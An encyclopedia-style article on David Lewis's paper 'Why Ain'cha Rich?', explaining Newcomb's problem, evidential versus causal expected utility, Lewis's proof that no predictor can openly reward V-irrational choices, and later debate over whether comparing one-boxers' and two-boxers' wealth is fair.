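# David Lewis's "Why Ain'cha Rich?": the reply to the charge that two-boxers end up poorer

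## Newcomb's problem and the one-boxers' argument from riches

David Lewis's *Why Ain'cha Rich?* (1981) is a four-page paper in decision theory, the study of how a person should choose when the outcome is uncertain. It is about Newcomb's problem, a puzzle in which people who take one box usually leave with a million dollars and those who take two usually leave with a thousand. One-boxers ask two-boxers, "If you're so smart, why ain'cha rich?" Lewis, a philosopher at Princeton, held that taking two boxes is still the rational choice.

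Many philosophers take the argument behind the taunt seriously. Ahmed and Price (2011), in *Arntzenius on "Why ain'cha rich?"*, describe it as the best-known argument for evidential decision theory, the view that we should judge an act by the outcomes it is evidence for. The argument counts against causal decision theory, the view that we should judge an act only by what it would bring about. Lewis defended causal decision theory and developed his own version of it.

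### The problem

The physicist William Newcomb invented the puzzle in 1960, and Robert Nozick introduced it to philosophers in *Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice* (1969). You are offered two boxes, a transparent one holding $1,000 and an opaque one holding either $1,000,000 or nothing. You may take the opaque box alone or take both, and you keep whatever is inside. A predictor has already forecast your choice. The opaque box contains the million if the predictor expected you to take only that box, and nothing if the predictor expected you to take both. You know all of this, and you know that the predictor is very good. Nozick describes a being who has never, as far as you know, been wrong about you, and who has often been right about people like you in the same situation.

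There are four possible results:

| | Predictor expected one box | Predictor expected both |
|---|---|---|
| You take only the opaque box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| You take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

In each column, the lower figure is $1,000 larger than the upper one. Two-boxing therefore dominates one-boxing, meaning that it does better in every possible state of the world. That looks like a conclusive reason to take both boxes.

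Dominance reasoning can mislead, though. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* gives the example of a student who reasons that studying is wasted effort whether she is going to pass the exam or fail it, so she had better not study. She mistakenly treats passing and failing as fixed, when studying changes the chance of each. Dominance reasoning is safe only if the states are independent of the acts, and according to the textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, causal and evidential decision theorists disagree about what "independent" means. Causal decision theorists require that your act have no influence on the state, while evidential decision theorists require that it give no information about the state. The contents of the opaque box are independent of your choice only in the causal sense, because your choice cannot change them but tells you a great deal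 about them. Each side therefore thinks the other is making something like the student's mistake.

### Two kinds of expected utility

On both theories, you should maximise expected utility, which is the average value of an act's possible outcomes, weighted by probability. The theories differ over which probability to use. Here M stands for "the million is in the opaque box", and dollars measure value, as they do for Lewis.

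Evidential decision theorists weight each outcome by the probability of the state given the act. Lewis calls the resulting quantity V and credits the theory to Richard Jeffrey. For the two choices it comes to:

V(one box) = 1,000,000 × P(M given one box)

V(both) = 1,000,000 × P(M given both) + 1,000

The second line has that form because a two-boxer gets the $1,000 in any case and the million only if it is there. Subtracting one line from the other shows that one-boxing has the higher V exactly when P(M given one box) exceeds P(M given both) by more than .001, the ratio of the small prize to the large one.

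Suppose the predictor is right 90% of the time about both one-boxers and two-boxers, the figure Wells (2019) uses in *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb's Problem*. A one-boxer finds the million nine times in ten, so V(one box) is $900,000. A two-boxer finds it one time in ten, so V(both) is $100,000 plus the certain $1,000, or $101,000. More generally, if the predictor is right with probability r about both groups, P(M given one box) is r and P(M given both) is 1 − r. The difference is 2r − 1, which exceeds .001 when r is above .5005.

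| Predictor's reliability | V(one box) | V(both) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | $500,000 | $501,000 |
| 50.05% | $500,500 | $500,500 |
| 90% | $900,000 | $101,000 |
| 95% | $950,000 | $51,000 |
| 99% | $990,000 | $11,000 |

So the puzzle does not need a superhuman predictor. With a prize this large, it only needs someone who predicts people's choices slightly better than a coin toss. The two kinds of error also don't have to be equally common. If the predictor never fails to spot a one-boxer, one-boxing has the higher V as long as fewer than 99.9% of two-boxers find the million. Ahmed (2019) derives this condition in *Frankfurt cases and the Newcomb Problem* for a case with unequal error rates of this kind.

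Causal decision theorists weight outcomes differently. They use the probability of each state that your act cannot affect, and they use the same probability for every act. Lewis calls this quantity U. Since the predictor has already filled or not filled the box, P(M) goes into both lines unchanged:

U(one box) = 1,000,000 × P(M)

U(both) = 1,000,000 × P(M) + 1,000

Two-boxing is ahead by $1,000 whatever P(M) is, whether you are nearly certain that the box is full, nearly certain that it is empty, or undecided. The predictor's reliability does not affect this difference.

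Allan Gibbard and William Harper, whose 1978 paper supplied the theory Lewis defends, described V as measuring an act's value as news and U as measuring how well the act serves your goals. The two usually agree, because an act that produces a good result is normally good evidence of it. They differ when an act is correlated with a result it doesn't cause. Lewis calls a choice V-rational if it maximises V and U-rational if it maximises U. In Newcomb's problem, one-boxing is V-rational and two-boxing is U-rational.

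### Two conditionals

Lewis also states the disagreement without arithmetic, as one about which "if" sentences should guide a choice. One-boxers are persuaded by the indicative conditionals that "if I take one box I will be a millionaire" and that if I take both I will not, while two-boxers are persuaded by the counterfactual that if I took only one box, I would be a thousand dollars poorer than I will be after taking both.

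The indicative and the counterfactual do not contradict each other. To judge the indicative, you add "I take one box" to your beliefs, and you should then expect a full box, since the predictor is rarely wrong. To judge the counterfactual, you hold the box's contents as they actually are and vary only your act and its effects, so the only thing that changes is whether you get the extra thousand. A one-boxer and a two-boxer can accept both conditionals and still disagree about what to do.

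People sometimes use counterfactuals that run backwards in time. *Two-boxing is irrational* gives the example of a man, obsessive about his eight hours of sleep, who went to bed at midnight and got up at eight. He can truly say that if he had got up at six, he would have gone to bed at ten. Philosophers call this a backtracking counterfactual, because supposing a different morning means revising the night before. Read that way, the two-boxer's conditional becomes the one-boxer's claim that if I took only one box, the predictor would have foreseen it and I would be rich. Lewis replies in a parenthesis that two-boxers are persuaded only by the ordinary kind, in which the past is held fixed. *Two-boxing is irrational* questions whether English usage favours the reading that Gibbard and Harper need, but grants that they can stipulate it. This seems right, because the argument is about which supposition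 matters for choice, not about grammar.

The counterfactual illustrates U and can also define it. In a 1972 letter to Lewis, Robert Stalnaker proposed replacing the probability of a state given an act with the probability of the conditional "if I were to do this act, that state would obtain". Gibbard and Harper developed the proposal. In Newcomb's problem, neither act affects the prediction, so "if I were to take one box, the million would be there" and "if I were to take both, the million would be there" are each exactly as probable as the million's being there. Using those probabilities in the sum gives the two lines for U above.

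The philosopher James Joyce's retelling, quoted in *Success-First Decision Theories* (Greene 2018), makes the counterfactual easier to see by removing the boxes. On Monday, a rich psychologist stops you on your way to the bank and offers you a thousand-dollar bill. The previous Friday, the psychologist paid a million dollars into your account if and only if the forecast was that you would refuse the bill. Your balance is already fixed, so refusing will not add to it, and many readers feel much less urge to refuse in this version. Yet the probabilities and payoffs are the same as before, and people who refuse the bill still tend to be millionaires.

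### The argument from riches

That fact is where the one-boxers' argument begins. Ahmed and Price set it out in steps, which Weatherson (2024), in *Why Ain't Evidentialists Rich?*, reports with slight changes of wording. In substance they are these:

1. In Newcomb's problem one-boxing has a higher average return than two-boxing.
2. Everyone can see that it does.
3. So one-boxing foreseeably does better than two-boxing.
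4. So a causal decision theorist has to choose the foreseeably worse option.

Ahmed and Price conclude that it is rational to adopt a strategy that everyone knows will in fact do better on average, even if causal decision theorists call it irrational.

The usual excuses for ending up poor are not available in Newcomb's problem. Rich people are not in general more rational than poor people, since a person can make a sensible bet and lose, or can be after something other than money. A monk is no worse a reasoner for being poor. In Newcomb's problem, however, both sides accept the stipulation that money is the only thing you care about. In *Riches and Rationality*, Gallow stages the dispute as a conversation over coffee between a one-boxer, Erica, and a two-boxer, Chloe, who have just played the game on television. When Chloe objects to the comparison of their winnings, Erica reminds her that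 "making money is the whole point of this game" and asks what comparison she would prefer.

Chloe also blames bad luck. She might have won $1,001,000, she says, and then nobody would have thought her foolish. Erica replies that Chloe's bad luck was predictable given her choice. If they played repeatedly against a 90% reliable predictor, Erica would average about $900,000 a round and Chloe about $101,000. Chloe could in principle stay lucky in the long run, but by the law of large numbers, the probability that her average differs from $101,000 by more than any given amount approaches zero as the number of rounds grows. Erica connects the long run to the single game with the principle that what is rational to choose once is rational to choose repeatedly, if the choice is the same each time. On her view, imagining many rounds turns a choice under uncertainty into one where you can be practically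 certain how each policy will turn out.

Two-boxers also cannot say that the result surprised them. A careful investor ruined by an earthquake has reasoned well on the information available, but the two-boxer has all the relevant information about the predictor beforehand and expects to find the box empty. Lewis admits this: "We knew what to expect."

In *Evidence, Decision and Causality*, Ahmed complains that causal decision theorists rely on a bare intuition that it matters how things would be if you acted otherwise, and that they keep to it against "overwhelming empirical evidence" that people who attend to such things consistently do worse. Calling the evidence "empirical" is a stretch because, as Schwarz observes when he discusses this passage in *Why ain'cha rich?*, it comes from imaginary repetitions of the game. No one has to run them, because the description of the problem already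 implies that one-boxers will mostly be rich if the predictor is reliable. This makes the gap in wealth harder to dispute, but it also means that the gap is not an independent test of the two theories.

### Two ways to read it

Ahmed and Price's four steps establish that two-boxers can expect to be poorer. Showing that two-boxers are irrational requires a further premise, and Wells distinguishes two forms the argument might take.

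One version of the missing premise is that a choice is rational if and only if it maximises expected return. Only one-boxing maximises expected return, so only one-boxing is rational. The argument is valid, but Wells objects that it assumes its conclusion. The expected returns it uses, $900,000 and $101,000, are values of V, so the premise amounts to evidential decision theory. Causal decision theorists reject the premise for the same reason they reject the theory, and if they calculate expected return with U instead, two-boxing has the higher expected return.

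Schwarz makes a similar complaint about the word "foreseeable". Ahmed uses it to mean what an agent can foresee on the evidence available when choosing, and he calculates the expectation from ordinary conditional probabilities. Judging decision rules by that standard amounts to asking whether they agree with evidential decision theory. Erica's long run does not avoid the difficulty, because the law of large numbers gives her good reason to believe that average winnings will settle close to V but no reason to think that acts should be ranked by V.

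The other form of the argument concerns what best explains the gap in wealth. Wells imagines two players, Eva and Casey, who face Newcomb's problem every month for many months. Each round they believe that they are making a one-off decision, and they remember nothing of earlier rounds. Eva always takes one box, Casey always takes both, and Eva soon becomes much richer than Casey. According to the argument, the best explanation is that evidential decision theory gives good advice and causal decision theory gives bad advice. Wells thinks that this is the better form of the argument, although he rejects it.

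This is a real improvement, because Casey can agree that Eva is richer without conceding anything about V or U. The inference is also familiar. If one of two chess players wins nearly every game, we conclude that she plays better without first settling on a theory of good chess. Similarly, someone with no view about decision theory might compare Eva's and Casey's bank balances and suspect that Eva is doing something right. Greene quotes a modest principle of this kind from Christopher Meacham: if we expect the followers of one theory to be generally richer than the followers of another, that is a prima facie reason to favour the first.

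But an inference to the best explanation is weaker when a rival explanation is plausible. The chess player's record would impress us less if we learned that she had started every game with an extra queen. Lewis similarly answers the taunt by saying that the one-boxers had a million dollars waiting for them before they chose.

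## Lewis's reply and his proof of a standoff

Lewis based the paper on a talk he gave in November 1978, at a University of Pittsburgh conference on conditional expected utility. He replies to the taunt that two-boxers never turned down a million dollars. By the time they chose, the predictor had foreseen their choice and left the opaque box empty. The most they could get was the visible $1,000, and they took it. In Lewis's view, they ended up poorer because "the riches were reserved for the irrational". The few two-boxers whom the predictor misjudged leave with $1,001,000, so the taunt does not apply to them.

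Lewis takes the general lesson from Gibbard and Harper's *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility*, which circulated as a discussion paper in 1976 and was published in 1978. The lesson is that if a very good predictor pays people handsomely for being predicted to act irrationally, irrational people will become rich.

Lewis says that the predictor "pre-rewards" irrationality rather than rewards it, because a reward normally results from what you did, and taking one box does not put the million there. If it did, one-boxing would have the higher U as well as the higher V, and causal decision theorists would take one box too.

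### Doctrine or common ground?

The moral sounds like a truism. If a predictor is good at telling who will wear a hat tomorrow and pays every expected hat-wearer a million dollars today, hat-wearers will be rich, but nobody will conclude that wearing a hat is rational. If irrationality could be rewarded in the same way on every theory of rationality, one-boxers would have to admit that a predictor could openly enrich people for choices that one-boxers think irrational. Riches would then be poor evidence of rationality by anyone's standard, and the taunt would no longer be a good objection to two-boxing.

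Lewis therefore asks whether the moral is common ground or one more piece of two-boxers' doctrine. If it is common ground, it holds whether true rationality is V-rationality, U-rationality or some third kind that nobody has thought of. If it is doctrine, one-boxers can consistently deny it. He concludes, with regret, that it appears to be doctrine.

V-rationality, unlike wearing a hat, depends on what you expect. Suppose you become confident that the predictor has left a large prize for people who make one choice and nothing for people who make the other. The prize is now probable given the first choice and improbable given the second. This gives the first choice the higher V, so it is V-rational, even if it was V-irrational before you learned about the prize. A predictor can therefore richly pre-reward V-irrationality only by surprise.

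Lewis notes that the prize has to be large enough to outweigh everything else at stake, though he gives no example. If the predictor left only $500 for expected one-boxers, two-boxing would still have the higher V, because a certain $1,000 is better than $500 at most. The predictor would be openly pre-rewarding one-boxing, a V-irrational choice. But one-boxers would usually leave with $500 and two-boxers with at least $1,000, so the charge that two-boxers end up poorer would not arise.

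U does not respond to the announcement in this way, since two-boxing stays $1,000 ahead whatever you learn about the predictor. So a predictor can pre-reward U-irrationality openly, as happens in Newcomb's problem.

The predictor could enrich people for V-irrational choices only by keeping its policy secret. Suppose you believe that a coin toss decided whether to fill the opaque box. The million is then 50% likely whatever you do, so V is $500,000 for one box and $501,000 for both, and an evidential decision theorist takes both. If the predictor had in fact filled the box only for people it expected to take one box, evidential decision theorists would end up with $1,000 each. They could fairly say that they had no way of knowing, which two-boxers in Newcomb's problem cannot say.

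Wells's careful restatement of the conclusion is that an evidential decision theorist can never be certain, when choosing, that the irrational choice will be richly pre-rewarded and the rational choice will not. This follows from the definition of V. If you expected people who chose differently to do better on average, their choice would have the higher V.

### The predictor who changes sides

To show that the moral is common ground, Lewis tries to construct a case in which one-boxers are the ones who end up poorer. He imagines that the predictor in Newcomb's problem changes policy. Until now, the predictor has left the million for people expected to make the U-irrational choice of taking one box. The predictor now announces that the million will go to people expected to make the V-irrational choice, whichever that is. If neither choice is V-irrational, the predictor will never leave a million.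 The predictor is as accurate as before and makes sure you are convinced, or nearly convinced, that the prediction about you is correct.

Lewis argues that this story contradicts itself, although it looks no harder to arrange than Newcomb's problem. By convincing you that a certain choice goes with a million dollars, the predictor makes that choice V-rational. But the story requires the same choice to be V-irrational given everything you know, including the announcement.

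Let x be your credence, or degree of belief, that the million is there given that you take one box, and let y be your credence that it is there given that you take both. One-boxing has the higher V exactly when x is greater than y + .001, the threshold from the original problem. Lewis's proof therefore takes three cases in turn, with x less than, equal to or greater than y + .001. He gives the credences in the table only as approximations. The dollar amounts are added here as illustrations, calculated as if you are 99% sure of the prediction in the first and last rows and certain that there is no million in the middle one.

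| Supposition | V-irrational choice | Your credences under the new policy | V(one box) | V(both) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x < y + .001 | One box | x near 1, y near 0 | $990,000 | $11,000 |
| x = y + .001 | Neither | x near 0, y near 0 | $0 | $1,000 |
| x > y + .001 | Both boxes | x near 0, y near 1 | $10,000 | $991,000 |

Suppose that x is less than y + .001, which makes one-boxing V-irrational. The predictor then leaves the million only for those expected to take one box. Since you trust the prediction, you think the million is almost certainly there if you take one box and almost certainly missing if you take both. That puts x near 1 and y near 0, so x is much greater than y + .001, which contradicts the supposition. In effect, the predictor is following the policy of Newcomb's original problem, in which one-boxing is V-rational.

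Suppose instead that x equals y + .001. The two choices tie, so neither is V-irrational, and the predictor has no V-irrational choice to reward and leaves no million. You know this, so x and y are both near 0. If both are exactly 0, x is less than y + .001, so two-boxing is ahead by the visible $1,000 and the choices do not tie.

The remaining possibility is that x is greater than y + .001, which makes two-boxing V-irrational. The predictor then leaves the million for expected two-boxers, so x is near 0 and y is near 1. But this makes x much less than y + .001, which again contradicts the supposition. Two-boxers would be collecting both the million and the thousand, which would not be irrational under either theory.

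If the new problem were possible, one of the three suppositions would have to be true, but each leads to a contradiction. Revising your answer as you go doesn't avoid the contradiction either. If you start by thinking one-boxing is V-irrational, the policy makes it V-rational and two-boxing V-irrational. The million should then go to two-boxers, which makes one-boxing V-irrational again.

### A gap in the case of a tie

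The approximate credences leave a small gap in the second case that Lewis does not discuss. Suppose that x is .001 and y is 0. Both are near 0, but x exactly equals y + .001. One-boxing offers a one-in-a-thousand chance of a million dollars, which is worth $1,000, and two-boxing offers a certain $1,000. The choices tie, and there is no contradiction.

To rule this out, your doubt x about the missing million has to be smaller than .001. Then x cannot equal y + .001, because y cannot be negative. Being "close to convinced", as Lewis puts it, does not guarantee that much confidence. You can rule out the other two suppositions with far less confidence. If you think the predictor is right with probability r about both one-boxers and two-boxers, the first supposition fails whenever r is at least .5005 and the third whenever r is at least .4995.

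This doubt would also be strange. You would have to suspect that the predictor might break the policy or fail to notice the tie, and think this slightly more likely if you take one box. Worrying that the predictor has misjudged you would not be enough, because in a tie the policy is to leave no million whatever the prediction is.

Strictly speaking, the new problem is possible for a subject with exactly this amount of doubt. But Lewis's main point survives, which is that no predictor can openly make people rich for V-irrational choices. In a tie, neither choice is V-irrational and the predictor leaves no million, so this case is not a counterexample.

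### What a deliberator can know

Lewis ends with an objection raised in discussion, that the new problem is possible and that the V-rational choice in it is to take both boxes. The objectors imagine a subject who is sure of acting V-rationally and infers that there is almost certainly no million to be had. The subject concludes that the V-rational choice is to take both boxes and get the thousand.

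If the reasoning is sound, the subject knowingly ends up with $1,000 in a situation where V-irrational people get a million. One-boxers would then be in the same position as two-boxers in Newcomb's problem, and would have to agree with them that a predictor can richly reward irrationality without surprising anyone.

This subject seems to belong in the first case, where one-boxing is V-irrational. The contradiction there came from x being near 1, but the objectors say that x has no value. On the usual definition, your credence in the million given one box is your credence that you will take one box and find the million, divided by your credence that you will take one box. If you are certain that you will take both boxes, your credence that you will take one box is 0, so the division is undefined.

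The objection works only if the subject is certain of not one-boxing. Suppose the subject knows one-boxing is V-irrational but sees one chance in 10,000 of doing it anyway, and is 99% sure that the predictor would have foreseen it. The credence in taking one box and finding the million is then .000099. Dividing by .0001 gives an x of .99, and the contradiction returns. Any smaller chance above 0 would give the same result.

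Lewis answers that people who are still deliberating are not yet sure, even implicitly, what they will do. He cites Jeffrey's *A note on the kinematics of preference* (1977) for the result that the decision problem "collapses" if the subject is already sure of taking both boxes. The distinction between V-rational and V-irrational choices is then undefined. This is a problem for the objectors, who need one-boxing to be V-irrational. V(one box) is calculated from x, so if x has no value, they cannot say that one-boxing has the lower V.

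Lewis then argues that a subject who is not sure what to do must be uncertain about their own credences, utilities or standards of rationality, since someone who knew all of these could work out what they were going to choose. He thinks uncertainty about the standards is the most plausible in this case. But a subject who is unsure which standards they will follow cannot be certain of doing the V-rational thing, and the objectors' reasoning started from that certainty.

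This answer assumes that while you are choosing, you do not give any of your options a probability of 0 or 1. Rabinowicz, in *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?*, calls this the "weak thesis" and lists Jeffrey among its defenders. He contrasts it with a "strong thesis", on which deliberators assign no probabilities to their options at all. The strong thesis would not suit Lewis, because on the usual definition of conditional probability it would leave x and y undefined in every decision, including Newcomb's original problem. Rabinowicz argues against the strong thesis and suggests that, even if it were true, evidential decision theorists could keep the conditional probabilities without the probabilities of the acts.

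The answer also assumes that you cannot be certain of choosing rationally while you are still working out what to do. In *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction*, Hájek rejects a similar assumption in an argument by the philosopher Isaac Levi. According to Hájek, you can be certain that you will choose rationally and still deliberate to discover which option is rational. Similarly, the objectors' subject might be sure of following V without yet knowing what V recommends.

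Lewis seems to anticipate this when he says that the subject cannot be sure "even implicitly". Someone who knows their credences, utilities and standards has all the information needed to predict their choice, and might count as implicitly sure of it. But if having the information is enough to make someone implicitly sure, Lewis is describing a subject who sees at once whatever follows from their beliefs. Hájek points out, in reply to a similar defence of Levi, that such a person has no need to deliberate.

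The objectors do get a case without a contradiction, at least briefly, if we allow the subject time to think. Before working out which choice is V-irrational, the subject gives some probability to making each choice, so x and y are both defined. The subject is certain of acting V-rationally, and the predictor leaves the million only for V-irrational people, so the subject expects no million on either supposition. Both x and y are therefore near 0, and two-boxing has the higher V. The proof's step from "one-boxing is V-irrational" to "x is near 1" does not apply, because it requires the subject to know that one-boxing is V-irrational.

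The case no longer works once the subject finishes the calculation and discovers this. If the subject then becomes certain of taking both boxes, x is no longer defined. If the subject keeps even a slight doubt about acting rationally, x is near 1, which makes one-boxing V-rational again. So the proof works for people who know which choice their own credences favour, and the objectors can avoid it only by having the subject stop deliberating early.

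Other parts of Hájek's paper help Lewis. Hájek argues that rational people need not be certain of their own rationality, and that their evidence may require some doubt about it. This makes Lewis's uncertain subject look ordinary. Hájek also prefers to treat conditional probability as basic rather than define it by division. You could then say how likely the million is if you take one box, even if you were certain you wouldn't. A subject who trusts the predictor and knows that one-boxing is V-irrational would presumably say that the million is very likely if they take one box. That puts x near 1 and restores the contradiction, without any assumption about what deliberators can know.

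### The standoff

Since the obvious argument for common ground fails, Lewis calls the result a standoff. Two-boxers can consistently hold that the one-boxers' millions prove nothing, because they believe the predictor pre-rewarded irrationality. One-boxers can accept that the predictor settled each box's contents before anyone chose and still consistently hold that the predictor pre-rewarded rationality.

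This is a limited gain for one-boxers. A predictor cannot openly make people rich for V-irrational choices, but only because the expectation of riches is what makes a choice V-rational. Two-boxers therefore cannot turn the taunt on one-boxers, but they also have no new reason to accept V as the standard. They can no longer hope, however, to answer the taunt with a principle that everyone already accepts.

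Later writers disagree about whether the standoff is permanent. Bales defends a deadlock in *Richness and rationality*, while Wells claims to have found a case in which evidential decision theorists foreseeably do worse, though not one in which the predictor richly pre-rewards a single choice. Lewis himself argues only that a two-boxer can, without inconsistency, expect to be poorer, end up poorer and still believe that two-boxing was rational. He does not claim to have refuted the one-boxers.

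## Whether the comparison of fortunes is fair

Two-boxers object to the comparison of fortunes when they say that the one-boxers had a million dollars waiting for them. A difference in wealth shows who chose better only if both people were in the same position when they chose, and the two sides disagree about what counts as the same position.

### Blue eyes and equal opportunity

Wells defends the two-boxers with a game he calls Bluecomb. It has the boxes and prizes of Newcomb's problem, but instead of a predictor, a reliable observer looked at your eyes yesterday and put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if they seemed blue. Each month, Blue, who has blue eyes, takes only the opaque box, and Green, who has green eyes, takes both. Blue usually leaves with $1,000,000 and Green with $1,000, but Blue wastes $1,000 every month by leaving the other box, and Green could never have done better. If blue-eyed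 players tended to take one box and everyone else tended to take both, one-boxers would be much richer on average. Nobody would conclude that one-boxing was rational, because the blue-eyed players had more money in front of them.

Wells thinks the gap in Newcomb's problem has the same kind of explanation. Suppose the predictor uses a brain scan and fills the box for people with a certain neural property, E. The predictions are reliable because one-boxers tend to have E and two-boxers tend to lack it. E then explains the gap in the same way that blue eyes do.

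Wells accepts that wealth can sometimes be a sign of rationality. In another of his games, a fair coin decides whether a box holds a $6,000 check or a $4,000 invoice, and you can take the box for free or pay $3,000 for it. People who take it for free gain $1,000 a round on average, and people who pay lose $2,000. This gap shows that the people who pay are choosing badly, because both groups get the check equally often. Wells therefore requires that, for a fair comparison, the players have an equal opportunity to succeed, with no systematic differences in circumstances outside their control.

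Evidential decision theorists can accept all of this about Bluecomb. Wells assumes that players know their own eye colour, and he notes that evidential decision theory then recommends taking both boxes. A green-eyed player learns nothing new about their eyes by taking one box, so doing so doesn't make the million more probable, and taking both adds $1,000. But in Newcomb's problem, players don't know what the predictor foresaw, and taking one box is strong evidence that it contains the million.

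An example in Neal's *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two* (2026) shows how much depends on this ignorance. In a story by Viger, Hefer and Viger that Neal discusses, a philosophy graduate student goes on a game show where the oracle asks her only whether she is a philosophy graduate student. She takes both boxes, finds the opaque one empty and looks foolish. Neal points out that she could have worked out in advance that it was empty, because she knew that philosophy students usually take both boxes and that the oracle had no other information. She was in Green's position, and an evidential decision theorist in her place would also have taken both boxes.

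We can remove this difference by changing Bluecomb. Suppose that players don't know their eye colour, that 90% of one-boxers and 10% of two-boxers have blue eyes, and that the observer never makes a mistake. One-boxing now has a V of $900,000 and two-boxing a V of $101,000, as in Newcomb's problem with a 90% reliable predictor. Evidential decision theorists would take one box. Two-boxers would reply that players still can't control their eye colour, and that the rich players are still rich because of it. So Bluecomb shows that a gap in wealth can be misleading, but people who disagree about Newcomb's problem will also disagree about this version.

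Neal takes the two-boxers' side when the predictor relies on statistics of this kind. He imagines a world where smoking is harmless but a lesion causes cancer and makes people likely to smoke, and he compares the players to people with the lesion. Someone might taunt a dying smoker with "If you're so smart, why are ya dying?" The smoker can answer, "Because I have the lesion, through no fault of my own." Neal finds this answer just as reasonable if the lesion works by making people adopt a decision rule that leads them to smoke. He admits that this is an intuitive judgement, and a committed evidential decision theorist might not share it.

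### What counts as an opportunity

Ahmed calls the two-boxers' reply the "opportunity defence" and argues that it conflicts with a popular view about free will. Harry Frankfurt described cases in which someone seems responsible for an act despite being unable to do otherwise. In the version Ahmed uses, a neurosurgeon called Black has secretly put a chip in Jones's brain. Jones cannot decide to vote for McCain unless a certain pattern of brain activity appears a few seconds earlier. If the chip detected the pattern, Black would make Jones vote for Obama. The pattern never appears, and Jones votes for Obama without interference. Many philosophers would say Jones had no opportunity to vote for McCain.

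Ahmed then replaces the votes with money. Jones can press a button marked O, which pays $1,000, or a button marked M, which pays nothing. If the chip detects the pattern that comes before pressing M, Black adds $1,000,000 whichever button Jones presses. Jones knows this, presses O and gets $1,000. This is a version of Newcomb's problem in which pressing M corresponds to taking one box.

Nobody was stopping Jones from pressing M, so he had an opportunity to press it. By the standard that applied to the vote, he had no opportunity to press M and miss the million, because Black had made sure this would not happen. Ahmed infers that Jones had an opportunity to get the million and cannot blame his poverty on a lack of opportunity.

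A two-boxer can reply that you have an opportunity to get something only if you would get it by choosing differently, with the past held fixed. The pattern had not appeared, so Jones would have got nothing by pressing M. Ahmed accepts that Jones had no opportunity in this sense. But in the same sense, Jones had an opportunity to vote for McCain, because without the pattern Black was not going to intervene. Two-boxers can therefore keep their defence by rejecting the usual description of Frankfurt's case. A two-boxer with no stake in the debate about free will gives up little by doing so.

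Ahmed also suggests, more tentatively, that lacking this kind of opportunity may not be a good enough excuse. He borrows an example from William MacAskill in which the opaque box may hold a wish that would save a million terminally ill children, and the transparent box holds a stick of gum. Ahmed thinks it is reasonable to blame someone who takes both. The example makes two-boxing look callous, but a two-boxer would reply that taking the gum has no effect on whether the children are saved.

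### A neutral criterion and a deadlock

Bales tries to say what a fair comparison requires without favouring either theory. He imagines a group of black-haired and blonde-haired people who each choose between buttons marked "black" and "blonde". The button that matches a person's hair pays $1,000,000 if the hair is black and $100 if it is blonde, and the other button pays nothing. If 99% of each group press the matching button, those who press "black" average about $990,000 and those who press "blonde" about $99, even though the blonde-haired people who pressed "blonde" chose correctly.

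According to Bales, a comparison of returns reflects the rationality of people's decisions only if their circumstances match in everything except the decision and whatever it makes a difference to. The comparison of button-pressers fails this test, as both sides can agree, because pressing a button does not change your hair colour and tells you nothing about it if you already know it.

In Newcomb's problem, whether the comparison is fair depends on what "makes a difference" means. If it means "causes", your choice makes no difference to what is in the opaque box. One-boxers usually face full boxes and two-boxers usually face empty ones, so their circumstances do not match and the comparison is unfair. If a choice makes a difference to whatever it is evidence about, the contents are allowed to differ. The comparison is then fair, and two-boxers lose their objection.

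One-boxers therefore need the evidential reading of "making a difference". But anyone who agrees that this reading is the one that matters for rational choice has already accepted the central idea of evidential decision theory. Bales concludes that the argument from riches ends in deadlock. He criticizes a simple argument for causal decision theory on the same grounds. Its premise is that rational people care about the difference their choices make, and it relies on the undefended assumption that making a difference means causing something.

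The deadlock is worse for one-boxers, because they use the comparison to try to change their opponents' minds. Two-boxers only have to show that they can consistently reject it, which is all Lewis claimed. They would have the same problem if they offered the comparison's unfairness as proof that two-boxing is rational.

### When two people face the same choice

Schwarz discusses a different test, Ahmed's, on which two people face the same choice if they have the same information when they choose. Ahmed holds that people facing Newcomb's problem have no evidence that relevantly distinguishes them from one another. On his test, they all face the same choice, and we can compare their average winnings. Erica, in Gallow's dialogue, uses a similar standard that also requires the same options, probabilities and desires.

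Schwarz thinks we should hold fixed all the relevant facts outside a person's control, including what is in the opaque box. Someone choosing between $1,000,000 and $1,001,000 then faces a different choice from someone choosing between nothing and $1,000. He imagines a dinner where known causal decision theorists choose from a five-star menu, while known evidential decision theorists choose between rotten rat meat and stale bread. The causal decision theorists eat better, but this is no evidence for their theory.

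The two standards give opposite results for the same players. Suppose 1,000 people take one box and 1,000 take both, and the predictor correctly predicts 90% of each group.

| | One-boxers | Two-boxers |
|---|---|---|
| Opaque box full | 900 people get $1,000,000 each | 100 people get $1,001,000 each |
| Opaque box empty | 100 people get $0 each | 900 people get $1,000 each |
| Average for the whole group | $900,000 | $101,000 |

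Two-boxers do better by $1,000 both among people with full boxes and among people with empty boxes, yet one-boxers do far better overall. Statisticians call this kind of reversal Simpson's paradox. By Ahmed's standard, the overall comparison is the one that matters, while by Schwarz's we should compare people with full boxes separately from people with empty ones.

Ahmed can point out that players do not know what is in the opaque box and must choose on the information they have. Schwarz can answer that this does not matter, because taking both boxes pays more whatever the box contains. Ahmed objects that any justification for singling out people whose boxes have the same contents begs the question. Schwarz agrees, but says that any justification for Ahmed's own standard does too. Grouping people by their information makes the averages match V, the quantity evidential decision theory maximizes,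 so that theory is bound to come out ahead. Causal decision theory is bound to win if we group them by the contents of the box instead.

We can also compare the theories by supposing that everyone follows the same one. Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, asks which theory a policy-maker should promote, through education for example, to make a population as well off as possible. If everyone followed causal decision theory, they would all collect the extra $1,000, but the predictor might also leave more of the opaque boxes empty. Let Δ be the increase in the probability of an empty box when everyone follows causal instead of evidential decision theory. The additional empty boxes cost each person $1,000,000 × Δ on average, so causal decision theory makes people richer if Δ is below .001.

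The result therefore depends on how the predictor works. If the predictor uses only facts that the policy does not affect, such as age and sex, Δ is 0 and causal decision theory wins. If the predictor can detect which theory people follow, perhaps from their brain activity, Δ could be close to 1 and evidential decision theory would win easily.

Two-boxers can accept both results. The policy-maker acts before the predictor and can influence the predictions, but someone standing in front of the boxes cannot. As Schwarz says, everyone agrees that if you could choose before the prediction whether to be the kind of person who takes both boxes, you should choose not to be. Sjölander's measure shows which theory would be useful for people to have, but two-boxers deny that this settles which choice is rational once the boxes are in place.

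### Rational people or two-boxers?

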